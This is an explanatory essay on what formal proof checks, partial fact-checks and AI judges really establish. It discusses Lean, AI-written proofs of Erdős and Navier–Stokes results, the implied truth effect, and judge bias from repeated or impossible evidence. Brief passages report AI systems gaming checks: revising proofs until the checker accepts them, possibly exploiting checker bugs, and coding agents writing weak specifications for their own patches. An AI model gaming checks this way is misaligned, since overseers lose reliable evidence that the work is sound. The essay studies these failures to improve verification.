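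Few people write out every logical step; most use commands that search for the steps, or ask a language model for the whole proof. These methods don't have to be reliable, because a small program called the *kernel* checks their output and accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Lean lets users put the word "sorry" where a proof is missing, or add axioms of their own, so a proper check has to rule out both.

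If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used. So if "good" means "proves the formal statement", then f, the pass rate of bad outputs in Bayes' rule, is close to zero. It makes no difference whether a professor wrote the proof or a model produced it after a million failed attempts.

The rate isn't exactly zero, because the kernel is itself a program. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 28 July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Programmers have written other versions of the kernel in other languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that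 a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developers have since fixed. Such a proof is very unlikely to arise by accident, but the risk is greater if an AI system searches for anything that the checkers will accept.

### Theorems that claim less than they seem to

The kernel has no information about what the author meant. It accepts this theorem:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
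  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The first line states that if a natural number n is less than 0, then n equals n + 1. The second line proves this by combining the assumption, named h, with the library's theorem that no natural number is less than 0. The two contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof is valid, but the theorem applies to no number because no n meets the assumption. The same proof would work if the conclusion were 2 + 2 = 5 or a famous conjecture. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*.

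A research theorem may have ten assumptions that are each reasonable but cannot all hold at once. This is harder to notice than a single impossible assumption, such as "n < 0" for a natural number n.

Default values can cause similar trouble. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can hide a mistake. In a simplified version of its example, a textbook defines s as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(s + 1), and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Every natural number n equals n + 0, so s doesn't exist, and neither does the r in the textbook's claim. In Lean, s is 0 and r is 1, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

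### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave problem 124 to Aristotle, the company's AI system for writing Lean proofs. Within hours, Aristotle returned a proof that Lean accepted.

There are two versions of the problem, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives formal statements of both. Each begins with whole numbers 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ that satisfy

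1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number n can be written as

n = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cᵣaᵣ,

where each cᵢ is 0 or 1, and each aᵢ has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base dᵢ. In the harder version, someone also fixes a whole number k ≥ 1. Each aᵢ must then be divisible by dᵢᵏ, and the numbers d₁ to dᵣ must have no common factor greater than 1.

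A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d. In the easier version these powers include d⁰ = 1, so every base supplies a 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 just satisfy the condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 29 can be written as 28 + 1, where 28 = 27 + 1 is a sum of powers of 3 and the other 1 is a power of 4. The harder version excludes d⁰, so it doesn't allow either 1.

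With the ones available, the answer follows from an old result called Brown's criterion. Take a list of whole numbers in ascending order, starting with 1. If each new entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries. Here the list contains all the powers of all the bases. Let x be the next entry. For each base d, the list so far contains 1, d, d² and so on up to some dᵐ⁻¹, and the next power, dᵐ, is at least x. The powers of d listed so far therefore add up to

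(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases and using the condition on the sum of the fractions gives a total of at least x − 1. So x is at most one more than the total, as Brown's criterion requires.

The argument fails in the harder version. If k = 1 and the bases are 3, 4 and 7, the same calculation guarantees a total of only x − 4, which is too small by 3.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then confirmed it with reservations, calling the proof a correct solution to a question Erdős had asked, but putting its difficulty at the level of a competition problem. Erdős and three co-authors had published the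 harder version in 1996, and Erdős alone had published the easier one in two collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as writing that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the resulting weaker problem.

Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. He also saw some evidence against it, since the 1996 paper does not mention such an easy solution, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

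Lean correctly accepted the proof of the easier version, and the formal statement matched what Erdős had printed in 1997, though it may not have matched what he meant. Comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed this, because the difference was between that text and the 1996 paper.

A Lean proof also does not establish that a result is new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of problem 333, believing no human had solved it. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977.

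### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to decide whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had proved that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI claims that this establishes statements C and D in the official formulation of the problem. A system of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and verifying a version in Lean.

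OpenAI released two proofs, one in Lean code and one in a paper written in ordinary mathematical English. The Lean kernel checked only the code, so Scientific American's statement that the certification "all but guarantees" the proof is correct applies only to the code. Mathematicians were mostly trying to follow the paper. According to *AI реши задача на 90 години*, a Bulgarian news report, experts thought the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page text very hard to learn from.

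On 6 October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen published their study of whether the two match. Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. They begin with a much smaller case, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, so the claim has a verified proof, but the argument they submitted is still wrong.

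They then report two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in equation 8.19, which concerns an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. The equation bounds the size of the result and its first m derivatives by the size of the original function and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorems use a bound with m + 5 derivatives of the original function, so they prove less than the paper claims.

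This mismatch appears harmless, given the reason for the extra derivative. Both proofs split the function into waves and add up a bound for each wave. The paper's bound shrinks like 1/|k|³ as the frequency |k| grows. On a two-dimensional surface, the number of waves near a given frequency grows in proportion to |k|, so the total is finite. The Lean proof uses a bound that shrinks like 1/|k|⁴, which is faster than necessary and requires one more derivative. If the paper's earlier estimates are right, its version of the equation follows, though the Lean proof reached its final theorem without using that version.

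The second mismatch, in equation 10.19, involves a different argument. The equation bounds a term involving the pressure in a region of radius R, as a step towards showing that two solutions have the same velocity. In the paper, the bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region. In Lean, it also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses more elementary inequalities. A formal proof can't just cite a book, so the model may have avoided the theorem because proving it would have been harder. The Lean bound has an extra term but holds at every moment, while the paper claims its bound only for almost every moment, so neither is simply a weaker form of the other.

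Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to how AI systems translate proofs. The system writes a Lean version, runs the checker, and revises the code until the checker accepts it. This loop doesn't reward staying close to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to get its code accepted. A coding agent that revises its patch until the tests pass has a similar incentive, but the outcome is better with Lean, because any proof Lean accepts does prove the formal statement.

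Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

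That reply is consistent with what the study found, but anyone who gives it concedes the main point, that the Lean check does not certify the paper. Someone who only wants to know whether a smooth flow can break down can rely on the code, provided its statement is faithful. A mathematician who wants to use equation 8.19 has to check the paper's proof of it.

The study's warning that such a translation may offer "no confidence" in the written argument is too strong. Many faulty proofs lead to false conclusions, and the Lean check rules that out for the main theorem. This should raise confidence in the paper somewhat, though far less than a line-by-line check would.

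### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, the day the study came out, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee gives OpenAI's count of formalised results as 300. The two figures are consistent if each manuscript has one main result, since 300 is about 42% of 722. In that case, more than 400 manuscripts have no Lean proof of their main result. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formalisation could contain errors.

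According to Mint, which cites Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors is at least that high, because experts had barely begun to read the release.

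Neither Mint nor Infobae reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument. But as the cubic example shows, a wrong argument can come with a valid Lean proof of the same theorem by another route. In that case the theorem would have stood, and OpenAI could have rewritten the argument instead of withdrawing the papers. The withdrawal therefore suggests but does not establish that the affected results had no Lean proof, or that the formal statement differed from the one in the paper.

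Lean can prevent only some of the errors that led to the 14 revisions. It can catch a faulty proof, but it can't detect that a paper omits a hypothesis in the formal statement or credits a theorem to the wrong person. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. Infobae reports that his main concern was the results without a Lean proof, which made up at least half of the total. Lee was also wary of the formalised results, and wrote that not all formalisations are correctly implemented.

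### How hard it is to read a statement

People who trust Lean proofs often argue that the remaining gap is small, because reading a statement is far easier than reading a proof. The best example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved it with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge says it is too long for any human to check. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had "full confidence" in the proof, Hindustan Times reports.

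The statement, by contrast, fits in a sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known series of trivial ones, has real part 1/2. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that the Lean and Mathlib communities separately checked that the formal version matches the accepted definition. Two independent tools also compared the five main theorems with the statements they were supposed to prove. Several checkers written separately from Lean's main kernel accepted the proof. On 22 November the main kernel was still checking a full export of the code.

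The argument works well here. Many mathematicians know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis means, and they can compare a short formal statement with it in an afternoon. If the definition of the zeta function comes from Mathlib, people wrote it for other purposes and others have used it to prove known facts, so a mistake in it would probably have been found.

A reader who doesn't know Lean well can miss an error even in a short statement. The condition in Erdős problem 124 involves fractions of the form 1/(d − 1), where d is at least 3. If someone wrote these using Lean's division for natural numbers, which rounds down, the expression would look like ordinary mathematics, but every fraction would become 0. The sum could then never reach 1, so no list of bases would satisfy the condition, and the theorem would be as vacuous as the one about n < 0.

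Longer definitions leave more room for such mistakes. In Nguyễn's thread, Buzzard mentioned the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, are always equal. At the time, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Stating the conjecture in Lean would have required defining both first, and a reader would have had to check those definitions, along with any new ones they depended on, to know what the short final line meant. Stating recent theorems can be a research project in itself. *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, a post on the blog Xena, reports that a team of grant-funded postdoctoral researchers produced Lean statements of 50 theorems from the journal *Annals of Mathematics*.

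The amount to read also grows when AI systems translate whole books. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have turned 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users soon disputed this in forum posts that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a user who examined the book said he could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error, even though Lean had accepted the code. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

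Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether the objects it defines exist, and so whether the text can be translated faithfully at all. Their proof uses families of equations for which no general method can decide whether solutions exist. The result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it has little bearing on whether a specialist can check one page of definitions in her own field, which is the usual task when somebody claims to have solved a famous problem.

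One practical way to reduce the risk of a wrong statement is to try to prove known facts about a new definition. Google DeepMind's page on problem 124, for example, also states the known converse, that if the bases can produce every sufficiently large number, then the fractions must add up to at least 1. If the definition allowed too many sums, the converse would probably be false, and an attempt to prove it would fail. But a definition that allowed too few sums could still pass this test.

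Another way is to have someone other than the AI system write the statement, so that the system cannot write an easier one, as coding agents did when they wrote incomplete specifications for their own patches. When Alexeev used Aristotle on Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final formal statement himself to guard against such exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This would not have helped with problem 124, because the missing hypothesis was already absent from the two collections that Erdős published in 1997.

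## A text in which only some claims were checked

A specialist can usually read an entire formal statement, but someone checking a long prose report often has time for only some of its claims. Readers then have to decide how much to rely on that partial check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report makes 20 claims and that its author gets one claim in five wrong. A checker compares 12 of the claims with their sources and corrects the errors she finds, which leaves an error rate of 2% among those 12. She never gets to the other eight, so their error rate stays at 20%. If errors occur independently, the chance that the report contains none is

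0.98¹² × 0.80⁸ = 0.785 × 0.168 = 0.13.

With no checking, the probability that all 20 claims were correct would have been 0.80²⁰, or about 1%. The checker also cut the expected number of errors from 4 to 1.84.

She might now put "60% verified" at the top of the report. The label is accurate, but the chance that the report still contains an error is 87%, and a reader could easily take the label to mean that the report is probably fine. Of the 1.84 errors expected to remain, 1.6 are in the eight claims she didn't check. Rechecking the other 12 would achieve little, because even if all of them were perfect, the chance of an error-free report would be only 17%. Checking the remaining eight to the same standard as the first 12 would raise that chance to 67%.

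The label also doesn't show which claims she checked. If the report's conclusion rests on three claims and she checked all three, there is a 94% chance that they are all correct. If she checked none of them, the chance is 51%.

Real errors are often not independent, since an author who misreads one source may get several claims wrong. In the extreme case, the eight unchecked claims are either all right or all wrong. The report then has a 63% chance of being free of errors, but a 20% chance of containing at least eight.

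### Which claims get checked

If the checker had picked her 12 claims at random, she would also have learned something about the other eight. An author who gets one claim in five wrong would make two or three errors in 12 claims. Finding none would be weak evidence of a more careful author, because by the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 correct claims rule out only error rates above 22%.

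Checkers rarely choose claims at random, because some take much less time to check than others. For example, a report on a town library might say that visits fell from 120,000 in 2024 to 90,000 in 2025, that the council shortened the opening hours in January 2025, and that the shorter hours drove visitors away. A checker with the library's records could confirm the visit counts and the date in a few minutes, but to confirm the cause, she would have to find out what else happened that year. If she has only an hour, she will probably skip the cause, which is the claim the council most needs to know about.

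Dates and figures may also be easier for the author to get right, in which case a low error rate among the checked claims is weak evidence about the rest. But if the checker starts with whatever looks doubtful, the claims she leaves may be more accurate than the ones she checks. Readers can't tell which has happened unless she explains how she chose which claims to check.

Checking every claim would still not be enough. Suppose the library closed for three months in 2025 for roof repairs, and the report doesn't mention it. In the nine months it was open, the library had 10,000 visits a month, exactly as in 2024, so the closure accounts for the whole fall. A checker who works through a list of the report's claims won't come across the closure. If the author drops the sentence about the cause, puts the shorter hours next to the falling visits and recommends restoring the old hours, every remaining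 factual claim is true, but the reader is left to infer, wrongly, that the shorter hours caused the fall.

Emphasis can mislead in the same way, for example if the fall in visits is in the title and the rise in books borrowed is on the last page. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) describes political versions of both faults. Hyperpartisan articles present real events in a highly biased way, and conspiracy theories often string true events together to reach a false conclusion. Fact-checkers typically put warnings only on blatantly false stories, so these other kinds carry no warning. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that readers might take the missing warning as a sign of approval.

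### Two experiments with headlines

In December 2016, Facebook began putting a "disputed" tag on news stories that fact-checkers had found false. For their first experiment, in the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans online and showed each 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half false. A control group saw no tags. Everyone else saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines.

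Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The warning tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. Pennycook and colleagues call this rise the *implied truth effect*. It was about a third as large as the drop for tagged headlines, and both effects were small. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

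The second experiment, in February 2019, had 1,568 participants, all of whom said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The marks were much harder to miss, with "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw that and "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

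| Headline | Would share, no marks | Would share, only FALSE marks | Would share, FALSE and TRUE marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked FALSE | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, marked TRUE | – | – | 46.0% |

When marks appeared only on false headlines, participants became more willing to share unmarked headlines, including false ones. This is the implied truth effect. For true headlines, having no mark in this group increased willingness to share nearly as much as a TRUE stamp did in a second group, where some true headlines were also marked. Adding the TRUE stamps removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it, so participants in the second group were less willing than the control group to share unmarked headlines, even true ones.

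The stamps may not account for the whole effect, because the researchers also explained them. They told the group with both stamps that an unmarked headline was unchecked, and the group with only FALSE stamps that it was either unchecked or found to be true. Even so, 16.0% of the first group and 38.3% of the second thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

Warnings can therefore do harm overall if they reach too few false stories. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase average belief in fake news and its spread if fewer than one in three false stories carried them. Their results for sharing fit that estimate (32%), while those for belief suggest a threshold nearer one in five (21%). They add that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked.

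### What a missing mark is worth

Readers who trust an unmarked claim more may be reasoning correctly. Pennycook and colleagues modeled a reader who follows Bayes' rule and found that such a reader should also believe unmarked headlines more when some false ones carry warnings.

A simplified version shows why. Let p be the reader's belief that a claim is true before she looks for marks. She thinks that checkers examined a share q of all claims, caught errors in those at a rate d, marked every error they caught, and never marked a true claim by mistake. A true claim is then certain to be unmarked. A false claim gets a mark only if somebody examined it and caught the error, which has probability qd, so it stays unmarked with probability 1 − qd. By Bayes' rule,

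P(true | unmarked) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − qd)).

With p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and d = 0.8, a false claim stays unmarked 60% of the time, and her belief that an unmarked claim is true rises from 0.70 to 0.7 / 0.88, or about 0.80.

That rise is correct if checkers were equally likely to examine any claim. But if the claim is about a cause and checkers examine only dates and figures, q is zero for that kind of claim. A missing mark is then not evidence either way, and her belief should have stayed at 0.70. The extra 0.10 is unjustified because she applied the average q for the whole text to a kind of claim that nobody checks.

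In the experiments, participants who trusted unmarked headlines more were right to do so on average. Each participant in the group with only FALSE stamps saw 20 unmarked headlines, of which 16 were true, compared with half of all headlines in the control group. The inference was wrong only for the four unmarked headlines that were false. The formula also gives 0.80 when p = 0.5 and qd = 0.75. On a real social network, checkers reach far fewer stories. If they examine one in 50 and the other numbers stay as before, belief should rise only from 0.700 to 0.703.

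If every examined claim is marked either TRUE or FALSE, an unmarked claim is one that nobody examined. True and false claims then go unmarked with the same probability, 1 − q, so belief in an unmarked claim stays at p. The check is informative only about the examined claims, and belief in one marked TRUE should rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.92.

The 20-claim report doesn't mark which claims were checked, because the checker corrected the errors she found and published only the overall share. On average, each claim has a 91% probability of being right, and a reader who doesn't know which 12 were checked can do no better than assign that probability to every claim. This underrates the checked claims, which are right 98% of the time, and overrates the other eight, which are right 80% of the time. Listing the 12 would correct both errors and take the checker almost no effort.

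### Later studies

Other experiments have had mixed results, and those that did not detect the effect are only weak evidence against it. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) tested similar tags on nearly 3,000 Americans in May 2017, placing them on four of six false headlines. On a scale from 1 to 4, ratings of the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when the other four were tagged "disputed" and by 0.04 when they were tagged "rated false". Neither rise was statistically significant, but the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment comes to about 0.03 on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small.

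Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, also found no significant change in belief in unmarked posts. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, and added a user comment correcting the claim to four of the six false posts. The comments barely reduced belief in the posts they corrected, so an effect a third of that size would have been very hard to see. A user comment also gives readers little reason to think anybody has checked the other posts, so the Bayesian account predicts at most a tiny effect.

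Studies of labels on AI-generated pictures have found the effect more consistently. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and labelled three of the six. The labels lowered belief that the events had happened, by 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar rise in two much larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total.

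In those two studies, participants judged whether a picture or an event was real, which is close to what the labels were about. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge the news claims printed with the pictures. An AI label only shows how an image was made, and false claims can also appear beside ordinary photographs. When labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures and more hesitant about true claims shown with labelled AI images. They were using a label about the image to judge the claim, and a summary by CISPA, the German research centre where several of the researchers work, reports that they relied heavily on whether a label was present.

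### Citations in AI-written answers

Chatbots often attach links to their answers, and a reader may take a link as a sign that somebody has checked the sentence before it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how such links affect trust. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own through a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

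Ding and colleagues added the citations after the answers were written. They cut each answer to three sentences if it was longer, ran a web search for it and attached the top results. Some participants instead got random links collected for other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

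Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and even moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but they may have checked mainly when an answer already looked wrong, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

For the other 90% of answers, participants took the citation as a sign of quality without checking it. Even a relevant link showed only that a search engine had found a page on the same subject, which might contradict the answer. The rise in trust was therefore at least partly unjustified, and almost entirely so with random links. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether a citation on one sentence makes readers trust the uncited sentence after it. Chatbots and their users' habits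 have also changed since early 2024.

### From headlines to reports

None of these experiments tested a long report in which some claims carry marks and others don't. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a complete news article, but the AI label applied to all of it. The label slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy and did not make people more worried about misinformation online.

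A report differs from a collection of headlines in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The headlines came from unrelated outlets, whereas one author usually writes a whole report. Twelve correct claims are some evidence that the author is careful, so readers may be justified in trusting the other eight a little more, even if nobody would ever have checked those eight. Likewise, an error in one claim should make readers more suspicious of the rest.

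The marks also differ, because fact-checkers on social media mark what is false, while a report's writer removes known errors and adds citations or ticks to what is sound. Pennycook and colleagues tested TRUE stamps only together with FALSE ones. If the result carries over, a report that marks exactly which claims were verified and explains that the rest are unchecked should not raise belief in the unchecked claims and may lower it. A general label such as "fact-checked" or "60% verified" is closer to the condition with only FALSE stamps, because readers can't tell a claim that passed from one that nobody examined. The implied truth effect is most likely to appear with such labels, in human readers and perhaps in AI judges, but we can't tell from the headline studies how large it would be.

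A general disclaimer that the text may contain errors doesn't solve this problem. When Clayton and colleagues showed people a general warning about misleading articles, belief in false headlines fell by 0.08 on a four-point scale, and belief in true headlines by 0.12. A "rated false" tag on a specific headline lowered belief in it by 0.34. In the library report, it would be better to state next to the sentence about shorter opening hours that nobody has checked the cause.

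## AI judges that are shown a partial check

Developers use AI judges to score outputs for training, moderate content and decide whether an AI system should revise its work again, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). A judge often sees the result of a check alongside the work. If the work passed a check for one property, the judge might become too confident that it has another. Similarly, people trust headlines without warnings slightly more when other headlines carry them.

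### Measuring false confidence

Suppose a judge reads a program and rates the probability that it is secure. In a new session, it rates the same program again, with a note that the program passed its functional tests. Let r₀ be the rating without the note and r₁ the rating with it.

Some rise may be justified. If L is the pass rate of secure programs divided by that of insecure ones, a judge that starts at r₀ should move, by Bayes' rule, to

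w = r₀L / (r₀L + 1 − r₀).

False confidence is the change in the rating minus the warranted change:

(r₁ − r₀) − (w − r₀) = r₁ − w.

On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, L is about 1.1 (93% divided by 85%). If a judge's rating rises from 0.40 to 0.55 (invented numbers), w is 0.42 and the false confidence is 0.13. A negative value would mean that the judge gave the pass too little weight. The formula assumes that the first rating doesn't already reflect evidence from the code that the program functions. If it does, the pass should change the rating even less.

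This measures a change in belief, not whether the first rating was accurate. A judge whose rating rises from 0.10 to 0.20 also counts as showing false confidence, even though 0.20 is closer to the benchmark's true rate of about one secure program in four.

The experiment would require many programs whose security is known, real passes, and, as a control, a neutral note of the same length. A brief search found no experiment that measures exactly this, so the evidence below is indirect.

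The closest research is on the *halo effect*, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models scored several traits of student essays. The measure of halo was the correlation between scores for different traits that a statistical model did not explain. On one set of essays, the median judge's correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. The models therefore seem no more prone to halo than people, though the values depend heavily on the statistical method.

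*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) guards against the halo effect by having a judge assess one criterion at a time. That may not help if the prompt already includes a passing result on another criterion.

### Reading the record of a check

A judge can also misread the check. In a November 2026 experiment, Gao asked two models to interpret records of 16 executed checks, varying whether the records were complete or missing and whether the model saw the text of the original issue. This produced 128 outputs.

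The models delivered 122 verdicts, all of them right. But only 95 of the 128 outputs reported the facts correctly and claimed no more than the check supported. Sixteen got facts wrong, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed too much. The remaining six appear to be the outputs without a verdict. With the Django flush test, for example, a model could correctly report that the test passed but go beyond the check by adding that explicit flushing works.

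Some of the 16 outputs with wrong facts may also have claimed too much, so between 11 and 27 of the 122 outputs with a correct verdict did (9% to 22%). Grading only the verdicts would have found no errors in these 122 outputs.

The experiment doesn't show whether the records caused the overreaching, because nobody measured how confident the models would have been without them. In an earlier experiment, Gao also found the opposite error. Under one set of conditions, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it declined to draw a conclusion that the facts supported.

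### Copies of one report

In some experiments, judges receive extra evidence that should barely change their belief. If three newspapers print the same agency report word for word, the second and third copies add almost no evidence to the first.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four judges by asking them whether 80 false claims were true or false. The claims were about invented people, so the judges could not compare them with anything they knew. Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets.

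| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports | Three differently worded reports, with a similar note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

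The copies warrant almost no change, so nearly all of the 65-point rise for Llama and the 69-point rise for phi4 is unjustified. The judges also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

Llama's verdicts seem to have depended on the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Adding more copies did not keep raising acceptance. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%.

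Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. Its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and it accepted none of the claims when told that the copies came from one source. It accepted 1% when given only a table listing the same wire story as the source of each copy, with no instruction to discount the copies.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro had ignored the extra copies, it would have gone back to 64%, its rate for a single report, so in a sense it overcorrected. The forced choice between true and false probably explains much of this. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after the copies and the note, a much smaller difference. It also discounted differently worded versions of one story, but less completely.

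These results show that some judges count how often a piece of evidence appears without checking where it came from. A judge could make the same mistake with a coding agent's log, which may repeat one test result several times, in the raw output and in later summaries. The results don't show that confidence spreads to other properties, because these judges were rating the same claim that the reports repeated.

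### Impossible statistics

Precise numbers can sway an AI judge even when they are impossible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (June 2026) had six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others. Depending on the version, it gave its claim with no support, with a plausible method, with that method and valid statistics, or with that method and impossible statistics.

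One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share of about 75%, the interval should be

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, which is nearly 60 times as wide.

They measured the source's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources).

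An influence of 0 means the source did not change the model's answer, and 1 means the model adopted the source's figure. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method raised the source's influence. Adding impossible statistics raised it about 74% as much, although they should have left it unchanged or lowered it.

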